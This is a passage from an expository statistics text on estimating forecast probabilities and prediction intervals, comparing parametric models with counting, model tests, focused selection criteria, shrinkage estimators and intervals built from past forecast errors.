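*An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) generalizes this comparison to linear quantities, such as the value of a curve at a point or its average over a range. If an interval must be valid over a large class of curves, the length it needs on a smaller class inside it depends on the largest difference in the target between a curve in the small class and any curve in the large class that the data cannot reliably distinguish from it. For a finite number of convex classes (classes that contain every average of their members), Cai and Low construct intervals that are within a constant factor of the shortest possible length on each class.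 However, such an interval is comparable in length to one built for the small class alone only if covering the larger class as well increases the required length by no more than a constant factor.

Adapting to unknown smoothness is easier for point estimates than for confidence intervals. Some estimators adapt with little or no loss of accuracy, but Cai and Low show in *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance measures* that in many settings an interval centred on such an estimate must either have poor coverage or be unnecessarily long. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, built confidence regions for a whole curve around adaptive estimates, but the size of these regions can adapt only over a limited range of models.

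The most useful exception is a restriction on shape. If the probability of rain never falls as humidity rises, the days just below today's humidity give a lower bound and the days just above it give an upper bound. On the earlier curve, where the probability is the square of the humidity, suppose today's humidity is 0.5. The average probability is 0.20 between 0.4 and 0.5 and 0.30 between 0.5 and 0.6, which bracket the true value of 0.25. Because the directions of the biases are known, the forecaster does not need to know L.

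If the true curve is flat, the forecaster can use all the days on each side, and the interval shrinks at the rate 1/√n. A steep curve requires a narrower range of days and gives a longer interval. The restriction rules out the bump, because the curve cannot rise and then fall. Cai, Low and Xia constructed intervals of this kind for monotone and convex curves, with a rule for choosing the range from the data. Their average length is close to the minimum for each curve, and they keep their coverage over the whole class. The gain is reliable only if the restriction holds. Rain may well become more likely with humidity, but the chance of an idle drilling week need not rise or fall steadily with the price of oil.

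For some other targets, no useful interval exists without restrictions on the distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, cite Bahadur and Savage's proof that the mean is one such target. An enormous value with a tiny chance of occurring can change the mean greatly but usually does not appear in the record. A probability avoids this problem because it is the mean of an outcome that is either 0 or 1.

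### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

A real model error may reduce coverage much less than the worst error of the same size. In the example with 240 observations, the neglected term 0.1εₜ₋₁ corresponds to M = 1.55. To a first approximation, it biases the autoregression's two-period response by 0.65 standard errors and lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 83%. An error of the same size in its worst form would lower coverage to 49%.

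The loss of coverage is smaller still when averaged over possible errors. Suppose the autoregression again has half the local projection's standard error, M is 1, and the error is equally likely to point in any direction in a 20-dimensional space. The typical bias is then about a fifth of the maximum, and average coverage is about 87%.

Montiel Olea and colleagues reply that the harmful errors are plausible and that standard tests have little power to detect them. The worst case in the 240-observation example supports this. In the two periods after a one-unit shock, the series responds by about 0.04 and 0.06 more than the autoregression allows. It then responds by less than the autoregression allows, with differences of 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and so on towards zero. Few economists could rule out such a pattern on theoretical grounds.

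Real errors are also unlikely to point in random directions. A short autoregression forces the effect of a shock to die out at a rate estimated from the first few periods. If the true effect lasts longer, the errors at long horizons all have the same sign.

The primer tests the methods on 400 artificial economies drawn from models of 207 quarterly US series. An autoregression usually had the lowest mean squared error, so the pessimistic bound is a poor reason to reject it for point forecasts. For intervals, the primer concludes that only local projections or autoregressions with very many lags reliably come close to nominal coverage across these economies.

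For forecast probabilities, the strength of the objection depends on the event. An error that turns a probability of 50% into 51% does little harm. For a rare event, the worst error is a tail slightly heavier than the model assumes, and such tails are common in real data. A forecaster who needs a short interval for such an event must have some reason beyond the observed data to trust the assumed tail.

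## Testing, selecting and averaging estimates

A forecaster who doubts the model can compute both estimates and use the data to choose between them or combine them. The gap between the plug-in estimate p̂ₘ and the counting estimate p̂_c estimates the model's bias, because the counting estimate is unbiased if it matches past occasions correctly. The forecaster can test whether the gap is zero, use it to estimate each method's error, or correct the plug-in estimate by part of it. Noise in the gap limits how well any of these strategies can work.

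### Testing the model first

The Hausman test, which the economist Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978, compares the gap between the counting and plug-in estimates with the gap's standard deviation, √(s_c² − s_m²), where s_c and s_m are the standard errors of the counting and plug-in estimates. The forecaster therefore needs only the two estimates and their standard errors.

In the stock-exchange data, the Poisson model gave a probability of 0.320 that another day without a transaction would follow, and counting gave 0.488. The standard errors are about 0.024 and 0.044, so the gap is about 4.6 standard deviations and the test clearly rejects the model. For the chance of another idle week in Alaska, the two estimates are 0.882 and 0.876, and the test does not reject the model.

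For two or more Alaskan rigs, the result depends on how the forecaster calculates the standard error. Using the counted share of three in 89 gives a standard error of 0.019 and a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Using the model's probability of 0.7% gives a standard error of 0.009 and a gap of 3.1 standard deviations. Neither figure is reliable, because the normal approximation is poor with three events.

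A common procedure is to report the plug-in interval if the gap is below 1.96 standard deviations and the counting interval otherwise. Its coverage has a simple formula in large samples, because the error of an efficient plug-in estimate is independent of the gap. The table gives the results for nominal 95% intervals when the plug-in standard error is half the counting one.

| Bias, in standard deviations of the gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
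|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test rejects the model | 5% | 17% | 52% | 85% | 98% |
| Coverage if the forecaster always uses the model | 95% | 59% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Coverage of the interval reported after the test | 93% | 63% | 52% | 82% | 94% |

Coverage is lowest, at about 47%, when the bias is around 1.6 standard deviations of the gap. The test fails to detect a bias of this size more often than not, although the bias is nearly three times the plug-in estimate's standard error. Coverage is slightly too low even when the model is right, because a right model fails the test only when the counting estimate is unusually far from the plug-in estimate, and in those samples the counting interval is more likely than usual to miss the true probability.

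In *Model Selection and Inference*, Leeb and Pötscher (2005) warn that ignoring the selection step makes later inference invalid. They add that the problem does not disappear in large samples, even if the selection method is consistent, meaning that its probability of finding the right model approaches one as the sample grows. A common way to achieve consistency is to raise the cut-off slowly with the sample size n, for example to √(log n) standard deviations. In the example above, this cut-off lowers the minimum coverage to about 28% with 1,000 observations and about 7% with a million.

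Consistency guarantees only that the test eventually detects an error that stays fixed as the record grows. At each record length, the test still misses smaller errors, and a higher cut-off makes it miss larger ones too.

Better standard errors cannot solve this. Leeb and Pötscher explain elsewhere that traditional theory assumes the model was chosen in advance, so it does not describe estimates made after using the data to choose a model. The true distribution of such an estimate depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error, and the data never determine that relative size precisely. A bootstrap that repeats the test in every artificial sample has the same problem, because it must use an estimated bias in place of the true one.

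### Selecting by estimated error

The forecaster wants to know which estimate is closer to the true probability, but a test only checks whether the model is right. Jullum and Hjort (2017), in *Parametric or Nonparametric*, developed a focused information criterion for comparing the estimates. The user chooses a quantity of interest, the "focus", and then estimates the mean squared error of each candidate for that quantity.

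With v_m/n and v_c/n for the variances of the plug-in and counting estimates and b for the model's bias, the mean squared errors are again approximately

model: b² + v_m/n, and counting: v_c/n.

The variances are easy to estimate, using the sandwich formula for v_m because the model may be wrong. The natural estimate of b is the gap, p̂ₘ − p̂_c. Squaring it overstates b², because noise makes the square positive even when b is zero. The average overstatement is κ/n, where κ = v_m + v_c − 2v_mc and v_mc/n is the covariance of the two estimates. Jullum and Hjort therefore subtract an estimate of κ/n and replace a negative result with zero. The score for the model is

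max(0, (p̂ₘ − p̂_c)² − κ/n) + v_m/n.

The score for counting is v_c/n, and the forecaster uses the estimate with the lowest score. The forecaster can compare several models at once, even if none is a special case of another.

The normal model for exponential waiting times, from an earlier section, provides an example. The event is that the next draw exceeds 3, and its true probability is 0.0498. Suppose that five of 100 draws exceed 3 and the fitted normal distribution gives 0.0228. The variances v_m and v_c are 0.0379 and 0.0473, and v_mc works out at 0.0323, so κ is 0.0206. (A forecaster would have to estimate these four numbers.)

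| | Estimated squared bias | Variance | Score | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.00053 | 0.00038 | 0.00091 | 3.0 percentage points |
| Counting | 0 | 0.00047 | 0.00047 | 2.2 percentage points |

Here the forecaster would choose counting, which is the more accurate method. But the gap varies between samples, and the criterion would select the normal model in about a quarter of samples of 100 draws and in less than 1% of samples of 400.

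The criterion can also detect high variance, which a test for bias would miss. For the probability of a draw above 2.25, the normal model has almost no bias, but its estimate has a variance of 0.221/n, more than twice the counting estimate's 0.094/n, so counting is better.

If the model is exactly right, v_mc equals v_m, and the rule selects the model whenever the gap is below √2, or 1.41, standard deviations. In large samples this happens with probability 0.843, so the criterion resembles a Hausman test at the 15.7% level instead of the usual 5%. A biased model passes less often with the lower cut-off. When the plug-in standard error is half the counting one, the worst mean squared error after selection is about 49% above that of counting, compared with about 110% for a cut-off of 1.96. However, when the model is right, the lower cut-off reduces mean squared error relative to counting by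 only 32%, instead of 54%.

If the forecaster selects an estimate and reports the usual interval for it, coverage can still fall to about 63% in the same example.

### One event or the whole distribution

The model that best estimates one quantity can be poor overall. Jullum and Hjort analysed the ages at death of 82 men and 59 women from Roman-era Egypt. The quantity they chose to estimate, called the focus, was the difference between the men's and women's median ages at death. The table shows four of their six candidate models.

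| Method | Median, men | Median, women | Difference | Estimated error of the difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (sample medians) | 28.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Exponential | 23.7 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Gamma | 26.7 | 21.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Gompertz | 31.8 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

The exponential model has the lowest estimated error for the difference in medians, although it appears to put both medians about four years too low. These two errors nearly cancel in the difference, and the model has only one parameter for each sex. The Gompertz model is the best of the five parametric models by Akaike's criterion, which is based on fit to the whole distribution, but it is the worst of all the candidates for the difference in medians. The ranking would change again for the probability of surviving to a particular age, so a forecaster should choose a model separately for each event.

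They also applied the criterion to average writing scores from 100 Pennsylvania schools, where the event was a score below y, for many values of y. Two parametric models did better than counting mainly near the tails and in some intervals on either side of the median. When they averaged the errors over all values of y, counting did clearly better.

Simulations in the same paper's supplement give the method modest support. Jullum and Hjort drew data from an equal mixture of a gamma and a Weibull distribution, and applied the criterion to exponential, gamma and Weibull models, all wrong but not badly so. With samples of 75 and 250, selecting by their criterion gave clearly more accurate estimates of event probabilities between 0.40 and 0.75 than selecting by Akaike's criterion or the Bayesian information criterion. Akaike's criterion did somewhat better for some smaller probabilities, and over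 the whole range it was about as accurate as theirs.

This test leaves out the counting estimate, because the two older criteria cannot rank it. Jullum and Hjort included the model-free estimate in a second set of simulations, but there they estimated the median, the 95% quantile, the standard deviation and the skewness instead of an event probability. The simulations therefore don't show directly how much a forecaster gains by letting the criterion choose between a model and counting when estimating the probability of an event. In the second set, choosing with the focused criterion was generally more accurate than always using the model-free estimate, except for skewness in large samples. In small samples, the older criteria did somewhat better for two of the four quantities.

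Nemes and colleagues used the criterion to study melanoma survival, and it selected an exponential model for men and a gamma model for women. Over the first three years, women lived an average of 65 days longer than men, with an estimated bias of only 0.7 days. Over five years, the difference was 165 days and the estimated bias 14 days, but the criterion still favoured the models because their variance was lower. Accepting that bias may be sensible for the estimate, but it is a drawback for the interval, which was 18% shorter than the model-free one, because the interval's length does not reflect the 14-day shift.

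The forecaster can average the estimates instead of choosing one. Jullum and Hjort suggest weights proportional to exp(−λ × score / counting score), where λ controls how strongly the weights favour low scores. If λ is zero, all estimates get equal weight, and if it is very large, the one with the lowest score gets almost all the weight. In the waiting-time example with λ = 1, the normal model gets a weight of 28% and the combined estimate is 4.2%. The forecaster still has to choose λ, by cross-validation or a similar method.

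### How much error a simple model can tolerate

The models above are alternatives to counting. A forecaster can also compare a simple model with a larger one that contains it, to find when the simple one is more accurate. An earlier section gave some of Hjort's limits, and the derivation shows why they are the same for every event.

Suppose the larger model has one extra parameter γ, the simple model fixes it at γ₀, and the true value is γ₀ + δ/√n. Let κ_γ/√n be the standard error of the estimate of γ in the larger model. For large samples, Hjort shows that n times the mean squared error is

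simple model: τ₀² + a²δ², and larger model: τ₀² + a²κ_γ².

Here τ₀² is the part of the variance that both models share, and the factor a measures how strongly an error in γ affects the quantity of interest. Since a² appears in both expressions, it cancels when they are compared, so the simple model is more accurate if |δ| is below κ_γ, meaning that the true γ is less than one standard error from γ₀.

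The usual 5% test detects an error at this limit only 17% of the time, so it is too lenient for choosing the more accurate estimate. The limit suggests switching to the larger model when the estimate of γ is one standard error from γ₀, while Akaike's criterion switches at 1.41 standard errors and a 5% test at 1.96.

The normal model needs a separate calculation. A Student t distribution approaches the normal as its degrees of freedom m increase, so the natural extra parameter is 1/m, which is zero for the normal model and cannot be negative. Hjort's 1994 paper *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate* (Hjort, 2026) shows that this boundary makes the t model compare better with the normal model. When the data are nearly normal, the t model's estimate of 1/m is often exactly zero, so the two models give the same answer. The normal model therefore tolerates an error of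 only 0.84 standard errors, which gives the earlier limit, m ≥ 1.458√n.

| Number of draws | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest degrees of freedom at which the normal model is more accurate | 15 | 46 | 146 |

In a t model with 15 degrees of freedom, a draw more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 0.23%, over twice the normal model's 0.1%. Hjort's approximation suggests that a forecaster with 100 draws would still do as well with the normal model as with the t model, because the degrees of freedom are hard to estimate. The approximation is for large samples and small model errors, so it is only a rough guide this far into the tail.

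The result extends beyond the t distribution. Suppose each draw is a normal value divided by a random scale S that is close to 1. With n draws, the normal model is more accurate if the variance of S is at most 0.343/√n. This means S can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.19 with 100 draws and about 0.10 with 1,000. Estimates of the mean alone are an exception, because heavier tails of this kind hardly affect which model is better for them.

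Hjort shows that subtracting the estimated bias from the simple model's estimate gives it the same large-sample variance as the larger model's estimate. The noise in the bias correction adds back all the variance that using the simple model had removed.

### Shrinking one estimate towards the other

A forecaster can correct for part of the estimated bias instead of all or none of it. Let s_g be the standard deviation of the gap and T the gap divided by s_g. Every method in this section that combines two estimates has the form

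p̂ = p̂ₘ − s_g d(T),

where d(T) is an estimate of the bias in units of s_g. The plug-in estimate sets d to zero, and the counting estimate sets d equal to T. Testing first means switching abruptly from zero to T when |T| passes the cut-off. If β is the true bias in the same units and the plug-in estimate is efficient under the model, the mean squared error is

s_m² + s_g² E[(d(T) − β)²].

The problem therefore reduces to estimating the mean β of a single normal observation T with variance 1. Hjort used this reduction to compare methods, and noted that switching between estimates at any fixed cut-off is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule is at least as accurate for every β and more accurate for some. A smoother alternative gives the less restrictive estimate a weight of T²/(1 + T²), which is 50% when T is one standard deviation from zero and 90% when it is three.

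Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, compare each rule of this kind with an oracle, a hypothetical forecaster who knows an upper limit on the size of the bias and minimizes the worst-case mean squared error under that limit. For each possible limit, they calculate the percentage by which a rule's worst-case error exceeds the oracle's. Their adaptive estimator minimizes the largest of these percentages, so the user doesn't have to choose a limit.

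The optimal rule has no simple formula, and they provide tables for it. A rule called soft thresholding comes close. It uses the plug-in estimate if |T| is below a threshold λ, and otherwise moves the counting estimate towards the plug-in estimate by λ standard deviations of the gap. The best threshold is approximately

λ = 0.45 − 0.24 log(s_m²/s_c²).

The more precise the model is relative to counting, the higher the threshold. In the stock-exchange example, λ is about 0.73 and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.037, so the estimated probability of another day without a transaction moves from 0.488 to 0.461. The estimate still shrinks towards the model even when the data clearly contradict it, but never by more than λ standard deviations of the gap.

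One of their re-analyses concerns the effect of newspapers on turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. The restricted estimate, from a standard regression, is that an additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09), but it can be biased if the effect differed between places or periods. The unrestricted estimate, which allows for such differences, is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). In the table, "excess over the unrestricted estimate" is the largest possible increase in mean squared error over always using the unrestricted estimate, and "excess over the oracle" is the percentage that the adaptive estimator minimizes.

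| Method | Estimate | Excess over the unrestricted estimate | Excess over the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unrestricted | 0.43 | 0% | 145% |
| Always restricted | 0.26 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Test with a cut-off of 1.96 | 0.24 | 87% | 134% |
| Test with the best cut-off, 1.43 | 0.43 | 39% | 82% |
| Optimal adaptive rule | 0.36 | 39% | 44% |
| Soft thresholding, λ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 25% | 46% |

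The test with a cut-off of 1.96 gives 0.24 instead of 0.26 because it uses a slightly more precise version of the restricted estimate. The paper's text gives 75% instead of 87% for the test's excess over the unrestricted estimate, but its formula supports the higher figure. The best cut-off for a test is almost the same as the 1.41 implied by the focused criterion, but soft thresholding still does better on both measures because it avoids the sudden switch. If the restriction is true, both adaptive estimates have a mean squared error about 40% below that of the unrestricted estimate.

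The same formulas show what a forecaster would gain or lose by soft thresholding between a normal model and counting.

| Probability of the event under the normal model | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean squared error if the model is right, compared with counting | 23% | 31% | 55% | 82% |
| Largest increase if the model is wrong | 11% | 17% | 43% | 114% |

This trade-off is worthwhile for common events. For rare events, the possible loss is as striking as the gain, and it occurs when the tail is misspecified, which is hard to rule out.

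Armstrong and colleagues found the same difficulty in a study of how schooling affects earnings. A simple regression put the return to a year of schooling at 7.1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A method that guards against differences in ability gave 10.2%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The adaptive rule returned 7.1%, but its mean squared error could be more than five times that of the cautious method. They suggest capping this increase in error, and with a cap of 50% the estimates were 8.0% and 8.5%. A supplier worried about a rare surge in demand would have good reason to use such a cap.

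No rule can beat the counting estimate for every size of bias when the target is a single probability. Such a rule can exist when the forecaster estimates several quantities at once and cares about their total error. Karamikabir and Arashi (2026), in *Restricted Nonlinear Shrinkage of High-Dimensional Residual Covariance Matrices in Multivariate Regressions*, use a rule of this type to combine restricted and unrestricted estimates of a large covariance matrix. Their rule shrinks only if there are at least three restrictions.

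### Why the intervals do not get shorter

The gain in accuracy does not carry over to confidence intervals, which must still allow for model errors too small to detect.

In the newspaper example, an interval of 1.96 unrestricted standard errors on either side of the adaptive estimate has between 90% and 98% coverage, depending on the bias. The same interval around the soft-thresholding estimate has a minimum coverage of about 93%. Both intervals are as long as the unrestricted one, which has 95% coverage whatever the bias. To guarantee 95%, the soft-thresholding interval would have to extend more than 2.1 standard errors, and the adaptive interval 2.3, so the more accurate estimate needs a longer interval.

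Users can get a shorter interval if they accept lower coverage. An interval that extends 1.62 standard errors on either side of the soft-thresholding estimate has 95% coverage when the restriction is true, but its coverage can fall to 87% when the restriction is false. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reporting both the best and the worst coverage of such an interval. Its worst coverage is much better than that of testing first, which can reduce coverage to 67% in the same example, but the interval doesn't help readers who need guaranteed 95% coverage.

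Hjort reached the same conclusion for simple and larger models, and proposed reporting the simple model's estimate when it seems more precise. The interval would come from a bootstrap that does not assume the simple model is correct. The mixed bootstrap would not be enough, because its interval leaves out the bias.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

Economists face a similar choice when they forecast several periods ahead. They can make an iterated forecast by applying a one-period model repeatedly, as with the autoregressions in the previous section, or a direct forecast by using a separate regression for each horizon, as in a local projection.

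*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (2006), by Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors, especially when the models could include many lags, and their relative performance improved at longer horizons. This is good evidence that efficiency can outweigh robustness in practice, since none of these autoregressions is likely to be exactly right.

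Frank Schorfheide explained in *VAR forecasting under misspecification* (2005) why either method can forecast better. He assumed local misspecification, so neither bias nor the imprecision of the coefficients dominates. He also derived a criterion that estimates the forecast error of each option and selects the number of lags and the method together, much as the focused criterion does for a single quantity.

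A forecaster predicting two periods ahead from today's value alone can estimate the one-period coefficient a and square it (the iterated method), or estimate the two-period coefficient directly by regression (the direct method). If the one-lag model is right and the unpredictable shocks have variance 1, estimation error in the coefficients adds about 4a²/n to the mean squared forecast error of the iterated method and about (1 + 3a²)/n to that of the direct method. The iterated method's advantage is therefore about (1 − a²)/n, which is small when the series is very persistent and a is close to 1.

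A one-lag model does not exactly describe the series from the previous section, Xₜ = 0.85Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ + 0.1εₜ₋₁. As the record grows, the iterated coefficient converges to 0.763, while the best two-period coefficient is 0.742. This gap adds about 0.0018 to the iterated method's squared error. Iteration is still more accurate up to about 130 observations, and the direct forecast is more accurate after that. But unpredictable future shocks add about 1.9 to the squared error of both forecasts, so in a long record the choice between them changes the total by at most about 0.1%.

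A forecast probability does not contain this unavoidable noise, so an error in the model matters more. The comparisons of iterated and direct methods also concern point forecasts, which depend only on the mean. The INARCH model fitted earlier to Poisson INAR data had the right mean, so comparing point forecasts would not reveal that it gave some event probabilities almost six percentage points too low.

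## Prediction intervals from models and from past errors

Many forecasters need a range for the outcome, such as the number of rigs at work next week, rather than the probability of one event. The choice between a model and past data usually matters less for such a range. After an idle week in Alaska, the probability of two or more active rigs was 0.7% under the Poisson model and almost five times as high, 3.4%, by counting. Both methods still give a 95% prediction interval of zero to one rig, because under each the probability of zero rigs is below 95% and the probability of zero or one is above it.

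### The range of the sample

Suppose a forecaster has 19 independent observations from one continuous distribution and wants a 90% prediction interval for the next one. The simplest model-free interval runs from the smallest observation to the largest. The new value is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 values, and it falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest, which has probability 2/20. The coverage is therefore exactly 90%, whatever the distribution. In general, the interval from the i-th smallest to the j-th smallest of n observations has coverage (j − i)/(n + 1).

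If the distribution is normal, the standard choice is Student's t interval,

x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ is the sample mean, s is the sample standard deviation and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, here 1.734. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the randomness of the new observation and the 1/n for the uncertainty about the mean. This interval also has exactly 90% coverage for 19 normal observations. Its expected length is about 3.51 standard deviations, compared with 3.69 for the range of the sample.

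Ignoring a correct model therefore makes the interval only 5% longer. In the earlier simulations, the intervals that counting gave for a probability were more than three times as long as those from a correct model.

The model still has an advantage at high confidence levels. The sample range needs 39 observations for 95% coverage and 199 for 99%, while a t interval can reach either level with as few as two. The range's coverage also varies somewhat more from sample to sample. Both intervals average 90% coverage, but the standard deviation around that average is about 6.5 percentage points for the range and about 5 for the t interval.

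### The right coverage from a wrong model

When the normal model is fitted to a long record of exponential waiting times with mean 1, its 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.96 to 2.96. Waiting times are never negative, and they exceed 2.96 with probability e^(−2.96), or 5.2%. The interval therefore has 94.8% coverage, almost exactly the nominal level, although the model is badly wrong.

The same model gave less than half the true probability of a draw above 3. The prediction interval's total miss rate does not reveal this error, because no draws fall below the interval, where the model predicts 2.5%, and about twice the predicted number fall above it. A supplier who set stock at the interval's upper limit would run out about twice as often as planned.

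The errors cancel this neatly only near 95%.

| Nominal coverage | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 53% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Outcomes below the interval | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 19% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The normal interval is also too long, because a quarter of it lies below zero. An interval from 0 to 3.00 would have 95% coverage, while the normal interval has a length of 3.92. A forecaster checking a model's coverage should therefore count the misses on each side separately and do so at more than one nominal level.

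### Intervals from past forecast errors

The range of past values works poorly for a series that drifts slowly, because recent values predict the next one much better than old values do. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, tried intervals based on past values for monthly inflation-adjusted exchange rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies. Their nominal 80% intervals contained the next month's rate only 38% of the time for Canada, and the best coverage was 68%, for the United Kingdom.

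A better method is to use the distribution of past forecast errors, an idea that Williams and Goodman introduced in 1971. Let n be the length of the record and τ the number of periods ahead. Lee and Scholtes build an 80% interval as follows:

1. Fit the forecasting method to the first w observations and forecast the value τ periods later.
2. Record the error, which is the observed value minus the forecast.
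3. Move the window forward by one period and repeat until the record ends. This gives n − τ − w + 1 errors.
4. Make a new forecast from the last w observations, and add the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors to it.

With 120 observations and a window of 30, the forecaster has 90 errors for one-step forecasts and 81 for ten-step forecasts. Random variation, imprecise parameter estimates and a wrong model all contribute to these errors. If the forecasts are too high by one unit on average, the errors centre on −1 and the interval moves down by one unit.

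Lee and Scholtes prove that the average coverage of these intervals converges to the nominal level if the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time and that averages over a long record converge to the true averages. The errors must also have a smooth distribution near the two quantiles. The forecasting method only has to use a fixed window, so it can be a wrong model or even an expert's judgement. If the window grew with the record, the early errors would come from forecasts based on less data than the final one and would tend to be too large.

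Their lemma that the errors of a misspecified model have a nonzero mean is not true in general. An autoregression with too few lags, for example, can have errors that average zero. The proof for the quantile method does not use the claim of a nonzero mean.

Their simulations use 120 observations and a nominal level of 80%. The stable series is Xₜ = 0.85Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is a random shock. A random walk has a coefficient of 1, so it does not tend to return to a fixed average.

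| Series and forecasting model | Model interval, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Model interval, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable series, right model | 79% | 78% | 74% | 73% |
| Stable series, exponential shocks treated as normal | 89% | 78% | 76% | 73% |
| Stable series, random walk model | 80% | 78% | 92% | 76% |
| Random walk, stable model | 78% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
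| Stable series, right model with 1 added to each forecast | 59% | 78% | 69% | 74% |

Building intervals from past errors lowers coverage by only about one percentage point when the model is right. When the model is wrong, these intervals still have one-step coverage of 78%, while the coverage of the model's own intervals ranges from 59% to 89%. The 89% agrees with the table for exponential waiting times, where an 80% normal interval had 90% coverage.

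The random walk model fails at ten steps because it assumes that the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon. For a stable series the variance levels off, so the model's intervals are too wide. Past errors show the levelling off directly, but intervals built from them still have too little coverage at ten steps, because 81 overlapping errors contain much less information than 81 independent ones. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead.

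Economists have long disagreed about whether inflation-adjusted exchange rates are stable series or random walks. The disagreement hardly matters for forecasts one month ahead. With a stable autoregression, model intervals covered 76% to 83% of outcomes across the nine currencies, and intervals from the quantiles of past errors covered 76% to 84%. Lee and Scholtes found that at longer horizons, the coverage of model intervals depended heavily on the choice of model, while intervals from past errors did well with either model.

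Past errors are also useful for methods that began as practical rules rather than probability models. The Holt-Winters method, for example, updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern after each observation. Its usual prediction intervals have a theoretical justification for only a few types of seasonal process, according to *Empirical prediction intervals for additive Holt–Winters methods under misspecification* (Yang, Tang and Yau, 2024). Yang and colleagues propose intervals built from past errors and prove that they are valid in large samples under mild conditions, even when the model is wrong.

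### How well model intervals have covered

The M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) examined the methods' intervals on the same series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal share in the data used for fitting, but much higher in later data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

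Part of this gap arises even when the model is right. Fitting brings a model closer to the observations it uses, so its residuals are smaller than its errors on new data. If a forecaster fits ten coefficients to 100 observations and bases a 90% interval on the size of the residuals, without correcting for the fit, the interval will cover a new observation only about 86% of the time. A wrong model or a changing process lowers coverage further.

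Simple models can still do well if they capture how persistent a series is. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) forecast averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years for 136 annual series, most about 150 years long. They separated stable series, such as growth in income per person, from persistent ones, such as interest rates. The table gives the median coverage of nominal 68% intervals for three of their six models.

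| Model | Stable, 10 years | Stable, 25 years | Stable, 50 years | Persistent, 10 years | Persistent, 25 years | Persistent, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Autoregression with one lag | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The autoregression works well for stable series up to 25 years ahead, and the random walk works well for persistent series 10 years ahead. The random walk's median coverage of 72% at 25 years is less reassuring, because coverage was below 39% in a quarter of the samples and above 84% in another quarter. At 50 years, each series provides only about two forecasts that do not overlap, so it is hardly possible to tell from the data whether any model is reliable. A forecaster could not collect enough past errors at that horizon either, so they have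 to depend on a model.

The shortest intervals were again among the least reliable. The model with independent observations had the shortest average interval in 88% of the samples of stable series at 10 years, and its median coverage was 50%.

In mortality forecasts, prediction intervals can have good overall coverage even when coverage differs widely between seasons. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, used five years of data to forecast weekly deaths in 23 countries up to two years ahead. They compared a standard negative binomial model with two types of interval based on past forecast errors. One type fits a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided version of the normal, with spread and skewness that vary over the year, and the other uses the raw quantiles of the errors.

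They also calculated an interval score, which is the length of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest limit. They took logarithms first so that large countries would not dominate the average.

| | Whole year | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
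| Coverage, negative binomial model | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage, skew-normal errors | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Coverage, raw quantiles of errors | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| Score, negative binomial model | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Score, skew-normal errors | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |
| Score, raw quantiles of errors | 0.398 | 0.534 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.260 |

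The model has the best coverage over the whole year, but only because its intervals are too short in winter, when the severity of influenza is hard to predict, and too long in autumn, and these errors offset each other. The skew-normal intervals have a better score in every season except summer. The raw quantiles make the fewest assumptions and have the worst overall score, which Duerst and Schöley think may be due to overfitting. The most successful method therefore fitted a parametric model to past errors.

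The seasonal differences affect the probabilities of individual events. Journalists had asked Duerst and Schöley whether deaths 10% above expectation in Germany in the winter of 2022/23 were unusual. For France, the skew-normal method puts the probability that a normal week has at least 10% more deaths than expected at up to 20% in winter and near zero in spring. The negative binomial model gives the same probability all year.

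### Split conformal prediction

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any sample size when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, point out that exchangeable data can be dependent, as cards dealt from a shuffled deck are.

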